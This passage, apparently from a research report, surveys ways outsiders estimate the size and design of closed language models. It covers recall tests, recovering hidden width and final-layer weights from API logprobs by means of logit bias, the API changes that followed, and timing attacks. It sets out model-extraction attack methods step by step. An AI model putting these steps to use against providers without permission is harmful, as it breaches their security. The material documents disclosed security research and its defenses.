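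Li also checks whether two versions share a base model by comparing the facts they get wrong. Two models trained separately will seldom give the same wrong founding year, for example. Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine obscure questions that both got wrong, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro matched on 56 percent of theirs. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched on fewer than 10 percent, as did the pairs Li compared at each later step up to GPT-5.4. Li found similarly low rates for models from different companies. The low rates suggest that OpenAI retrained the model or changed it substantially each time, so a size estimate for GPT-5 may not apply to GPT-5.4. These GPT comparisons are small, with 11 to 48 questions per pair that both models got wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the result.

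Bluffing makes a model look larger, the opposite of what refusing does. When GPT-4.1 fails a question in the hardest tiers, it gives a wrong answer 98 or 99 percent of the time instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If wrong answers aren't penalized, its lucky guesses raise its score. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion parameters without a penalty but 1.3 trillion when each wrong answer loses two points. The same penalty raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. The penalty therefore changes which model looks larger, so comparisons between companies whose models guess at different rates are unreliable.

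### Models with more than a trillion parameters

The calibration set has few very large models. The biggest are two versions of Kimi, with about a trillion parameters each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is nearly three times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameter count, and Li warns that the usual interval understates the uncertainty of estimates above a trillion.

Results for the DeepSeek models show why. With extended reasoning, V4-Pro's score gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion parameters, which is reasonably close to its true size. Without extended reasoning, the estimate is 181 billion, about a ninth of the true size. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score without extended reasoning gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion, and even the bottom of the 90 percent interval is about 480 billion. Someone who tested both models this way without knowing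 their sizes would have concluded that Flash was about eight times as large as Pro.

V4-Flash also shows that this method doesn't produce a true lower bound. A parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, but most models don't fill that capacity with the kinds of facts on the test. A developer that trains longer on rare facts can therefore get a higher score from a model of the same size. In the three hardest tiers, 43 percent of the questions are about computer science researchers, so a company that uses more computer science papers in training will appear to have a larger model.

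The line probably flattens above GPT-5.5. That model already answers at least 95 percent of the questions in the first five tiers, so a larger model could improve very little except in the last two. On the line, a tenfold increase in size raises the average score by 15.9 points, which is a total of 111 points across the seven tiers. GPT-5.5 has 33 points left to gain in tier 6, so most of the other 78 would have to come from tier 7, where it scores 20. If a model ten times larger gained fewer than 111 points, the formula would underestimate its size.

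Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are inflated because Tier 6 consists of questions it answered correctly during sorting. Its 94 percent score on that tier and the line's estimate of 7.3 trillion parameters therefore mean little. Li's questions are also public now, so newer models may have seen them in training. He can generate a fresh set from the same databases, but he would also have to retest the calibration models.

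### Completing passages from famous books

The main weakness of testing models on obscure facts is that their training data differs. Nikolić's method, from May 2026, is meant to avoid this problem by using texts that appear many times in every general-purpose model's training data, such as the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. If all models have trained on a text about equally often, differences in how well they have memorized it should come mainly from their size.

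The procedure has five steps:

1. Take 37 famous texts and cut fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, at random places.
2. Ask the model for the next word after each fragment, with extended reasoning turned off. Each text and length gets 100 fragments, and each fragment gets five differently worded prompts. An answer counts as correct if any of the five prompts produces the right word.
3. Do the same with four obscure recent texts, and subtract the model's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the famous ones. This helps separate memory from general skill at guessing words. Keep both the original and the adjusted figures, which makes 444 numbers per model.
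4. Reduce these to a single index, *z*, with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum that differs most from model to model.
5. Convert the index to a size with a curve fitted to 19 dense open-weight models: size in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62*z*).

Each additional unit of *z* multiplies the size by about 1.9. In a leave-one-out test, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić therefore halves the estimate for a closed model to get a lower bound. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 866 billion parameters, so the lower bound is 433 billion.

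He also compares the closed model with each of the 19 dense ones. He calculates how much more accurate the closed model is on each text, then averages the differences. A statistical test gives the probability of an average advantage this large if each text's difference were equally likely to favor either model. If the probability is below 5 percent, he treats the closed model as the larger one. When he compared the dense models with each other, about 91 percent of such verdicts were correct. The final bound is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the closed one beats, whichever is higher.

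The assumption about training data seems sound. If some companies had trained much more heavily on particular books, the ranking of texts from easy to hard would differ between models. The rankings of the famous texts were mostly similar, with an average correlation between two models of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts.

### Why the bounds are so low

Nikolić's lower bounds held for all 16 open-weight MoE models, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true total. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its bound was 111 billion. WizardLM-2 has 176 billion, and its bound was 151 billion. That bound held only because the method halves the curve's estimate, which was 302 billion. Sixteen successes out of 16 are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17 percent.

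The bounds are low partly because the curve comes from dense models. An MoE model uses only a few of its experts for each word, so it may complete passages no better than a much smaller dense model. Before halving, the estimates for the 16 MoE models were typically about 43 percent of the models' true sizes. But they ranged from 20 to 172 percent, so no single multiplier would correct a bound for a closed model.

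On Li's factual questions, by contrast, MoE models score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total parameter count. Recalling an isolated fact and continuing a passage word for word may depend on the experts in different ways, though neither paper tests this.

The direct comparison also can't give a lower bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense models in the calibration set. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all have bounds of 405 billion because they beat those models, but their true sizes could be several times higher.

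### The two methods on the same models

The table compares results for six closed models. Li's figures come from the current line, using scores without extended reasoning.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's estimate before halving | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 billion | 21 billion | 12 billion |
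| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 139 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 572 billion | 405 billion |

The results for GPT-4.1 don't strictly contradict each other, since a model with 2.2 trillion parameters also has at least 111 billion. But the estimates differ by a factor of 18 for GPT-4.1 and 6.5 for GPT-5.4. The methods also disagree about which model is larger. By factual recall, GPT-4.1 is twice the size of GPT-5.4, while by next-word recall, GPT-5.4 is a third larger.

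If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are both MoE models, that could explain much of the gap. MiMo-V2-Pro's unhalved estimate was only a fifth of its true size. If the estimates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were too low by the same factor, the models would have about 620 and 820 billion parameters. The GPT-5.4 figure is within Li's 90 percent interval for that model, which starts at 330 billion, and the GPT-4.1 figure is just below his interval, which starts at 670 billion. The MoE explanation nearly works for both, but only if the estimates are as far off for OpenAI's models as for MiMo-V2-Pro, the worst case among the open models.

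GPT-4.1's tendency to guess probably accounts for some of the rest. With a one-point penalty and the floor, its factual estimate drops from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion. Training for conversation may also make a model worse at continuing a text, even if it has memorized the words. A developer worried about copyright might go further and train its models not to recite books. Nikolić acknowledges that such deliberate suppression would make his method underestimate a model's size. Factual recall gives the larger estimate for all four OpenAI models in the table, by a factor of up to 24. A difference this large and consistent suggests that the way OpenAI trains its models affects at least one of the tests.

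For Claude Sonnet 4 the gap is reversed. The next-word method gives a lower bound of 405 billion parameters, above the top of Li's interval, 157 billion. The next-word bound is more believable, because the model refused most of the harder factual questions and is less likely to refuse a request for the next word of a famous passage.

Nikolić reads the identical bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 as a sign that OpenAI stopped making its main models larger and improved them in other ways. The bounds are weak evidence for that because they come from the direct comparison, which can return only the sizes of the 19 dense models. Both OpenAI models beat a dense model with 111 billion parameters but not those with 124 billion or more. Two models of quite different sizes could easily do the same, especially if one has more experts.

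GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, offers some outside evidence on which method is more accurate for OpenAI's models. Its factual score corresponds to 245 billion parameters, which would make it larger than GPT-3, while its next-word estimate is 17 billion. GPT-3.5-turbo is much narrower than GPT-3, so the lower figure is much more plausible unless the model has many experts.

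## Recovering the hidden dimension from API logits

Around the start of 2024, two groups of researchers calculated the width, or hidden dimension, of GPT-3.5-turbo from numbers that OpenAI's API returned. They found that the model is narrower than GPT-3, and OpenAI confirmed that one group's result was exactly right. No estimate based on price, benchmarks or memorized text has been confirmed in this way. But OpenAI has since changed its API to obstruct the method, and a model's width is weak evidence of its size.

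### Why logits reveal the width

A model's last step multiplies a vector *h* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width, by a table *W* with one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits, *z*:

z = Wh

*z* has one entry for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, but the model computes every entry from the *d* numbers in *h*. The logits therefore can't vary independently.

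A toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. The rows of *W* are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C, (2, −1) for D and (−1, 2) for E. If a prompt produces *h* = (1, 2), the logit of D is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The table gives the logits for three prompts.

| Prompt | *h* (outsiders can't see it) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
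| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Someone who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is the second minus the first. Any other prompt would also give a multiple of the first list plus a multiple of the second. If the width were 3, it would take three lists to build all the others. An outsider can therefore find the width by collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counting how many are needed to build the rest. In linear algebra terms, the table of logits has a rank of at most *d*, and in practice the rank almost always equals *d*.

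Chips round their numbers, so with a real model no list is an exact combination of others. Researchers deal with this by using singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table into simple patterns and gives the strength of each one, called its singular value. The toy table has singular values of 9.4, 5.8 and 0. If rounding changed the first logit in the third list from 2 to 2.01, the last singular value would be about 0.005, still less than a thousandth of the one before it. The procedure for a real model is:

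1. Send somewhat more prompts than the model's width could plausibly be.
2. For each prompt, collect the logits of the same set of tokens. The set doesn't have to be the whole vocabulary, but it also has to be larger than the width.
3. Calculate the singular values and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Find the steepest drop, measured as a ratio. The number of singular values before it is the width.

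If there are too few prompts, all the singular values are substantial and there is no clear drop.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open-weight models. Their estimate of the width was exact for three, including LLaMA 65B (8,192), and too low by one for two others. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757, although the true width is 768. At higher numerical precision, they found that the model does use all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen are so weak that rounding normally hides them.

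### From partial logprobs to full lists

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned logits. OpenAI's and Google's returned logprobs instead. A token's logprob is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token but changes with the prompt. In the toy model, this number is 3.94 for the first prompt, 5.42 for the second and 5.07 for the third. The third list of logprobs is therefore no longer the second minus the first, and the measured width would be 3 rather than 2.

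Subtracting each list's own average solves the problem, because it also removes whatever the model subtracted. The toy lists then become:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 | −4.6 |

The third list is again the second minus the first, and the width comes out as 2.

Getting complete lists was harder. OpenAI's API returned only the five highest logprobs, and the top five tokens differ from prompt to prompt, but the method needs values for the same thousands of tokens every time. The researchers got around this with logit bias, a setting normally used to encourage or discourage particular words by adding a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. At the time, the API applied the bias before calculating the logprobs it returned, so a user could push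 any token into the top five.

Suppose that the toy model's API returns only the two highest logprobs. For the second prompt, these belong to D and C. To find E's logit relative to D's, a user adds 10 to E's logit. The API now returns −0.03 for E and −4.03 for D, which puts E ahead by 4. Without the extra 10, E would be behind by 6, which matches their actual logits of −1 and 5. Repeating this for A and B gives the remaining logits relative to D's.

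If each response includes five logprobs, one must be for the reference token, so each request yields four logits. Collecting the logits of all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Measuring the width takes fewer, because it requires logits for only slightly more tokens than the width. For a width of 4,096, about 4,200 tokens and 4,200 prompts would be enough. That is about 1,050 requests per prompt, or 4.4 million in total.

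Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests further by making the model repeat a single token. They added a large bias to that token and a slightly smaller bias to four others. The model then wrote the first token over and over, and each time the API also returned logprobs for the other four. Each repetition made the text one token longer, so a single request covered many different prompts.

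### The widths of five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the method on five of its models. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, though one member was at OpenAI.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
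| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers published the first three because OpenAI had since retired those models, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request.

The recovered widths support the guesses that Gao published on EleutherAI's blog in 2021, which he based on test scores. Gao matched ada to the 350-million-parameter model in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and babbage to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The paper lists a different width for each of its eight models, and the widths recovered for ada and babbage, 1,024 and 2,048, match those same two models. Carlini and colleagues didn't test curie or davinci, and Gao's figures for them still rest on scores alone. The width of babbage-002 matches that of the 760-million-parameter model, so OpenAI had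 reused the babbage name for a narrower model.

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the table *W*, the model's final layer, for less than $20 in total. They recovered it only "up to symmetries", because different tables can produce the same logits. In the toy model, doubling every number in *W* and halving every number in *h* changes nothing that an outsider can see. More generally, for any invertible *d*-by-*d* table *G*,

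(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so outputs alone can't distinguish *W* from *WG*. After the researchers corrected for this by aligning their tables with the real ones, the typical error per number was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open-weight models, random numbers gave an error of about 0.02.

The same data also indicated that ada and babbage use LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm. Most models use one of these two methods to rescale the final vector before multiplying it by *W*. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers. This removes one dimension, but LayerNorm usually then adds a fixed offset, which hides the loss. RMSNorm, which LLaMA uses, doesn't subtract the average. If a researcher subtracts the average response from every response, the offset cancels out and the measured width of a LayerNorm model falls by one, as it did for both ada and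 babbage.

The method works only on the final layer. Earlier layers include nonlinear steps, and after even one such step the outputs are no longer linear combinations of each other. The method therefore can't determine the number of layers.

### The estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* in March 2024, the same month that Carlini and colleagues withheld theirs. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same method independently, but they don't report any confirmation from OpenAI.

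The researchers first had to deal with an API that could return any of several slightly different sets of logprobs for the same request, possibly because copies of the model were running on different hardware. Mixing numbers from different sets would have spoiled the result. The gap between the two most likely tokens was slightly different in each set, and adding a bias to other tokens didn't change it. The researchers therefore left those two tokens unbiased and used the gap to identify which set a response came from. This meant they got three logits per request instead of four.

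In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of next-token probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. In their tests on small open-weight models, the singular values of the combined lists had dropped at exactly the true width. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the drop came somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought this was too high, because corrupted responses add dimensions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two. About 500 corrupted lists, or one in twelve, would explain the difference.

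The figure of 4,096 is therefore partly a guess, and the argument from powers of two is weak for OpenAI because five of the eight widths in the GPT-3 paper aren't powers of two, and neither is babbage-002's. A width of 4,608 would fit the measured range without assuming that any responses were corrupted. It is also a multiple of 128, the size of each attention head in the largest GPT-3 models. The withheld measurements can't easily settle the question, because they are for earlier versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and the researchers deleted their data. At either width, the model is less than two-fifths as wide as the largest GPT-3, whose width is 12,288.

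### How little width reveals about size

Finlayson and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's parameter count by comparing its width with that of known models. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5-turbo likely had a similar number of active parameters. They added that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts.

The rule of 12*d*² parameters per layer, which comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives a formula for the whole model:

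parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives 6.4 billion parameters. One GPT-3 model has that shape and 6.7 billion parameters. Most of the difference is in the table that turns tokens into vectors, which the formula leaves out. For the largest GPT-3 model, which has 96 layers, the formula gives 174 billion parameters, compared with the published 175 billion.

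These calculations rely on knowing the model's depth, which the API doesn't reveal. Developers tend to keep depth and width in similar proportions, but they don't have to. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 2 to 207 layers. One with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the prediction error of a model with GPT-2's shape (48 layers and a width of 1,600). By the formula, the wide model has only 1.3 billion parameters, about a fifth of what its width would normally suggest.

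A 3 percent difference in error matters to a developer because, on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, reducing error by that much takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. This gives some support to Finlayson and colleagues' argument that unusually wide or narrow models perform worse, but the penalty is small enough that a dense model could still be several times larger or smaller than the usual value. For example, a dense model with 20 billion parameters, the withdrawn figure for GPT-3.5-turbo, would need 79 to 99 layers, depending on which width is right.

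The formula does not usefully estimate the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. The table shows its results for four DeepSeek models, using figures from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Width | Layers | Formula | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 38 billion | 37 billion | 671 billion |
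| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 38 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 8.7 billion | 13 billion | 284 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 40 | 12.6 billion | 8 billion (reading), 16 billion (writing) | 552 billion |

The true totals are 18 to 44 times what the formula gives. V3 and V4-Pro have the same width and depth, so an outsider who knew both couldn't tell that one is more than twice as large as the other. V4-Flash has the width that Finlayson and colleagues guessed for GPT-3.5-turbo, but about 42 times as many parameters as the GPT-3 model with that width.

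*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts V3's parameters layer by layer. The formula gives 0.62 billion parameters for a layer of V3's width, but a typical V3 layer has 0.19 billion in attention and another 11.3 billion in 257 experts of 44 million each. Each token passes through only nine of those experts, eight that the router picks and one that every token uses. Attention and those nine experts have 0.58 billion parameters in total, close to the formula's figure for a dense layer.

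This is why the formula comes so close to V3's active parameter count. It is also within a factor of 1.6 for the other three models, but four designs from one company are weak evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. For the leaked GPT-4 design, with 120 layers and an implied width of about 10,700, the formula gives 165 billion active parameters, while the reported count is 280 billion.

Width is more useful for testing a claim about a model than for estimating its size. Measuring a width far from 10,700 for GPT-4 would have cast serious doubt on the leaked figures. Carlini and colleagues say their method would have worked on GPT-4's API, but they didn't have permission to test that model.

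The logits can also help outsiders tell whether a developer has changed a model. Every list of logits a model produces is a combination of the same *d* lists, which depend on *W* and so serve as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model and found that it fitted that checkpoint's fingerprint but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. If a closed model's answers change but its logits still fit the old fingerprint, the developer has probably left *W* alone and changed something else, such as hidden instructions. Earlier size estimates would probably still apply. A new fingerprint is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can change *W* without changing the model's size.

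### How OpenAI and Google changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020, but didn't realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December and gave them the standard 90 days to respond, according to a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic didn't need to change anything, because its API had no logit bias setting.

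OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs but separated them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user worked out that the bias still influenced which token the model wrote but no longer changed the logprobs the API returned. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, mentions that users could now see the top 20 logprobs instead of the top 5. That is still far too few for this method, and the 20 tokens vary with the prompt. Separating the bias from the logprobs makes the width more expensive to measure, but not impossible, because a user can still work out the logits by adjusting the bias until the model switches to a different token.

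Users lost a convenient way to see the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of answers. Someone using a model to sort news headlines, for instance, could previously add a large bias to each category name and read off all their probabilities. When a developer asked for this in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another user replied that OpenAI was trying to prevent it so that nobody could steal its models. A category among the top 20 tokens still appears, so the loss matters mainly to people who need to compare unlikely answers.

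As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page still offers logit bias on some models, but the setting may not always have worked. A developer reported in *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all* that it had no effect on GPT-4o and several other models, though another user had found it working the month before. The developer also noticed that the API returned coarse logprobs for unlikely tokens, such as −22.125 and −25.5, which OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest eighth. This rounding would raise the singular values that should be close to zero, and could hide the drop that marks the width.

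Carlini and colleagues also considered other defenses. Removing logit bias entirely would stop the method but break programs that use logit bias to control a model's output. Adding random noise to the logits would work but could make the model less useful.

A developer could also fake the width by adding extra columns to *W* and multiplying them by random numbers, keeping the effect too small to matter to users but large enough to look like real dimensions. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. Anyone who measures a closed model's width today therefore has to consider that the developer may have inflated it.

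### Whether to publish such findings

The two groups disagreed about what they had found. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a security flaw. They justified publishing by arguing that the flaw existed whether or not they described it, and that others could easily discover it, as Finlayson's group did. To limit the harm, they waited to publish until OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs.

Finlayson and colleagues considered the leak a useful feature and saw no need for the companies to change anything. In their view, knowing the width doesn't help a competitor copy a model or improve its own, but access to the logits lets customers check whether a company has altered the model they are paying for. It could also expose a company that was secretly selling someone else's open-weight model in violation of the model's license.

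OpenAI cites competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, and both are also arguments against publishing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it, and that having the final layer might improve other attacks. Publication also hurt ordinary users, who lost a feature because of research into something few of them cared about.

Revealing only a model's width seems to pose little danger, since a width of 4,096 is compatible with both 7 billion and 284 billion parameters. Extracting the final layer is more serious because it reveals some of the model's actual weights, and the researchers chose not to do this for GPT-3.5-turbo. They also withheld that model's width, but this protected much less because Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate of it within the month.

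## What restricted APIs still reveal

The 2024 methods for measuring a model's width relied on settings that OpenAI and Google have since restricted. The companies' strongest models now return little besides text, though anyone can still time their responses. With more limited access, researchers have estimated the width, depth and size of open-weight models from one logprob at a time, identified the number format of GPT-4o's logits, and learned the basic design of another OpenAI model from its response times.

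### What the main APIs return

OpenAI's API still has an optional logprobs field, listed in *Create a model response*, but not every model supports it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, developers can request logprobs or set the temperature only with reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they offer neither. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning and should still return logprobs. Some older models also return them. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 logprobs from GPT-4.1 nano.

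Google stopped providing logprobs for new Gemini models within about a year of introducing them. In July 2025 it announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In August 2026 a developer asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply on Google's forum said this was intentional and applied to all "3.X models".

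Anthropic gives outsiders the least. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, lists logprobs and logit bias as settings the service ignores. The service also treats any temperature above 1 as 1.

### Width from one logprob at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced NightVision, which needs only the logprob of the token that the model outputs. Like the 2024 methods, it collects a table of logprobs, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, and counts the independent patterns in it. Filling the table is the hard part because, without logit bias, an outsider sees a token's logprob only when the model outputs that token.

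NightVision gets around this by sampling from the same prompts over and over:

1. Find 20,000 prompts that leave the model very unsure what comes next. Strings of five random characters, such as Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, work well because the model has probably never seen them.
2. Ask for one token after each prompt, up to a million times, at a temperature of 2. Record each token and its logprob.
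3. Put the results in a table and delete the row or column with the largest share of gaps. Repeat until no gaps remain.
4. Calculate the strength of each pattern in the remaining table, find where the real patterns give way to rounding noise, and count the real ones. Round the count up to a multiple of 128, since most developers choose such widths.

The high temperature makes unlikely tokens appear more often. After one of the prompts, the 100 most likely tokens accounted for 68 percent of the probability at the normal temperature of 1 but only 14 percent at 2. Raising the temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it doesn't change how many patterns there are. Requesting the top 20 logprobs wouldn't help much, because a given prompt gives the same 20 tokens every time.

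A calculation shows why the method needs so many samples. Suppose a model chooses among 100,000 tokens with equal probability. After 800,000 samples from each of 20,000 prompts, only about 120 tokens would appear under every prompt. After 900,000 samples from each, about 8,500 would, which is enough to measure any width below 8,500. Real models assign tokens unequal probabilities, so rare tokens take longer to appear, but deleting the rows and columns with the most missing entries reduces the number of samples needed.

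Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, after tuning it on seven others. The estimated width was off by 23 percent on average. It was exact for four models and within 10 percent for 12. The worst errors were between 49 and 64 percent, on dense Llama, Granite and Qwen models.

The number of samples probably accounts for many of the large errors. In the 2024 studies, the strength of the patterns dropped sharply at the true width, but with NightVision it declines gradually. For OLMo-3 7B, whose width is 4,096, the program searched between 3,585 and 4,730 and got very close to the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B has the same width, but even with the full million samples per prompt, the program searched between 1,655 and 3,077, so it couldn't have found the true value.

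NightVision's average error was only 9 percent for mixture-of-experts models. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because each token uses only a few experts. But none of the mixture-of-experts models they tested is wider than 2,048, and narrow models need fewer shared tokens, so the lower error may have little to do with experts. It also doesn't show that NightVision would work on a closed model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, which has a width of 7,168.

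### Depth and size from the time to the first token

Once it has a width, NightVision estimates depth from the time a model takes to read a long prompt. The outsider sends prompts of various lengths, asks for a single token and times the response. The work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so with long enough prompts it takes up most of the time:

time ≈ β × depth × length² × width + α

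The constants α and β come from measuring how long models of known design take to read a prompt. Suppose that, after subtracting α, a known model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes one second to read a prompt, and the target, with a width of 5,120, takes two. The target's depth is then 32 × 2 × 4,096 ÷ 5,120, or about 51 layers.

The timing reveals only the product of depth and width, so any error in the width estimate also causes an error in the depth estimate. If the width estimate is half the true value, the depth estimate will be double the true value. The parameter estimate will be half the true value, because it is proportional to depth times the square of the width.

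NightVision estimates the parameter count by assuming a dense model with the proportions of Llama 3, which has about 13*d*² parameters per layer (where *d* is the width) plus two vocabulary tables. This is nearly the same as the older rule of 12*d*² per layer, so it also misses most of the parameters in a large mixture-of-experts model.

For models above three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53 percent on average, even though Ellis and colleagues used the true widths. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which were off by 16 percent for depth and 14 percent for size. With estimated widths and the largest budget, the average error in size for the larger models was about 65 percent. Below three billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100 percent because attention no longer took up most of the time.

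The test was also easier than a real attempt on a closed model. Ellis and colleagues knew each model's vocabulary size and, where possible, used its published proportions instead of Llama 3's. They ran each model on a single chip, one request at a time. A commercial service spreads a model over many chips and queues requests. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks, notes that queueing and processing the prompt take up most of the time to the first token.

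Different chips were less of a problem. Ellis and colleagues fitted the formula on Nvidia H200s, applied it to models running on A100s, and again got errors of about 50 percent. But the correction requires timing several other models on the target's hardware, which is difficult when a developer serves only its own models.

The method would also give wrong estimates for a model with an unusual design. Some layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use a form of attention whose compute grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square. These models needed a different value of β, and an outsider can't tell whether a closed model needs one too.

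### Two million dollars for an approximate width

Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters require more than 200 billion tokens of queries. At $10 per million input tokens, the price given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that comes to more than $2 million. Their typical budget of about 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million. Nearly all of it would go to measuring the width, since they set aside only 10 million tokens, or $100, for the timing.

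In 2024 Carlini and colleagues needed no more than $800 to find the exact width of a GPT-3.5-turbo version. Part of the cost difference comes from Astra's higher price per token, but NightVision also uses more tokens. Ellis and colleagues estimate that it uses 12 to 190 times as many, counting only cases where it came within 30 percent of the true width.

That ratio understates the gap with what was possible in 2024, because it is based on a slow version of the older method, which gets one logprob per request and covers the whole vocabulary. With five logprobs per request, the older method took about 4.4 million requests to measure a width of 4,096. NightVision averages about 40 tokens per request, so 200 billion tokens amounts to five billion requests, which would take 58 days to send at 1,000 per second.

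Ellis and colleagues did not test any commercial models, and NightVision's first stage can't be used on the strongest ones now. They assumed that a modern API returns at least the chosen token's logprob, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude and the Gemini 3 models don't return even that. Reasoning is another obstacle, because the hidden text a model writes before answering can differ each time, so repeating a prompt no longer samples from the same probabilities. The most plausible targets at OpenAI are GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off.

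### The number format of the logits

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, presents a method for finding out how precisely a model stores its logits. A single request can be enough if the API returns 20 logprobs. A computer can store only certain numbers in a given format, and the gaps between them are wider in formats with fewer bits. These gaps aren't visible in the logprobs, but the logprobs differ from the logits by the same amount for every token after a given prompt, so an outsider can search for that amount.

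Suppose that a very coarse format can store only multiples of 0.25, and that a model has three possible tokens:

| Token | Logit | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | −0.577 |
| B | 1.75 | −1.077 |
| C | 0.50 | −2.327 |

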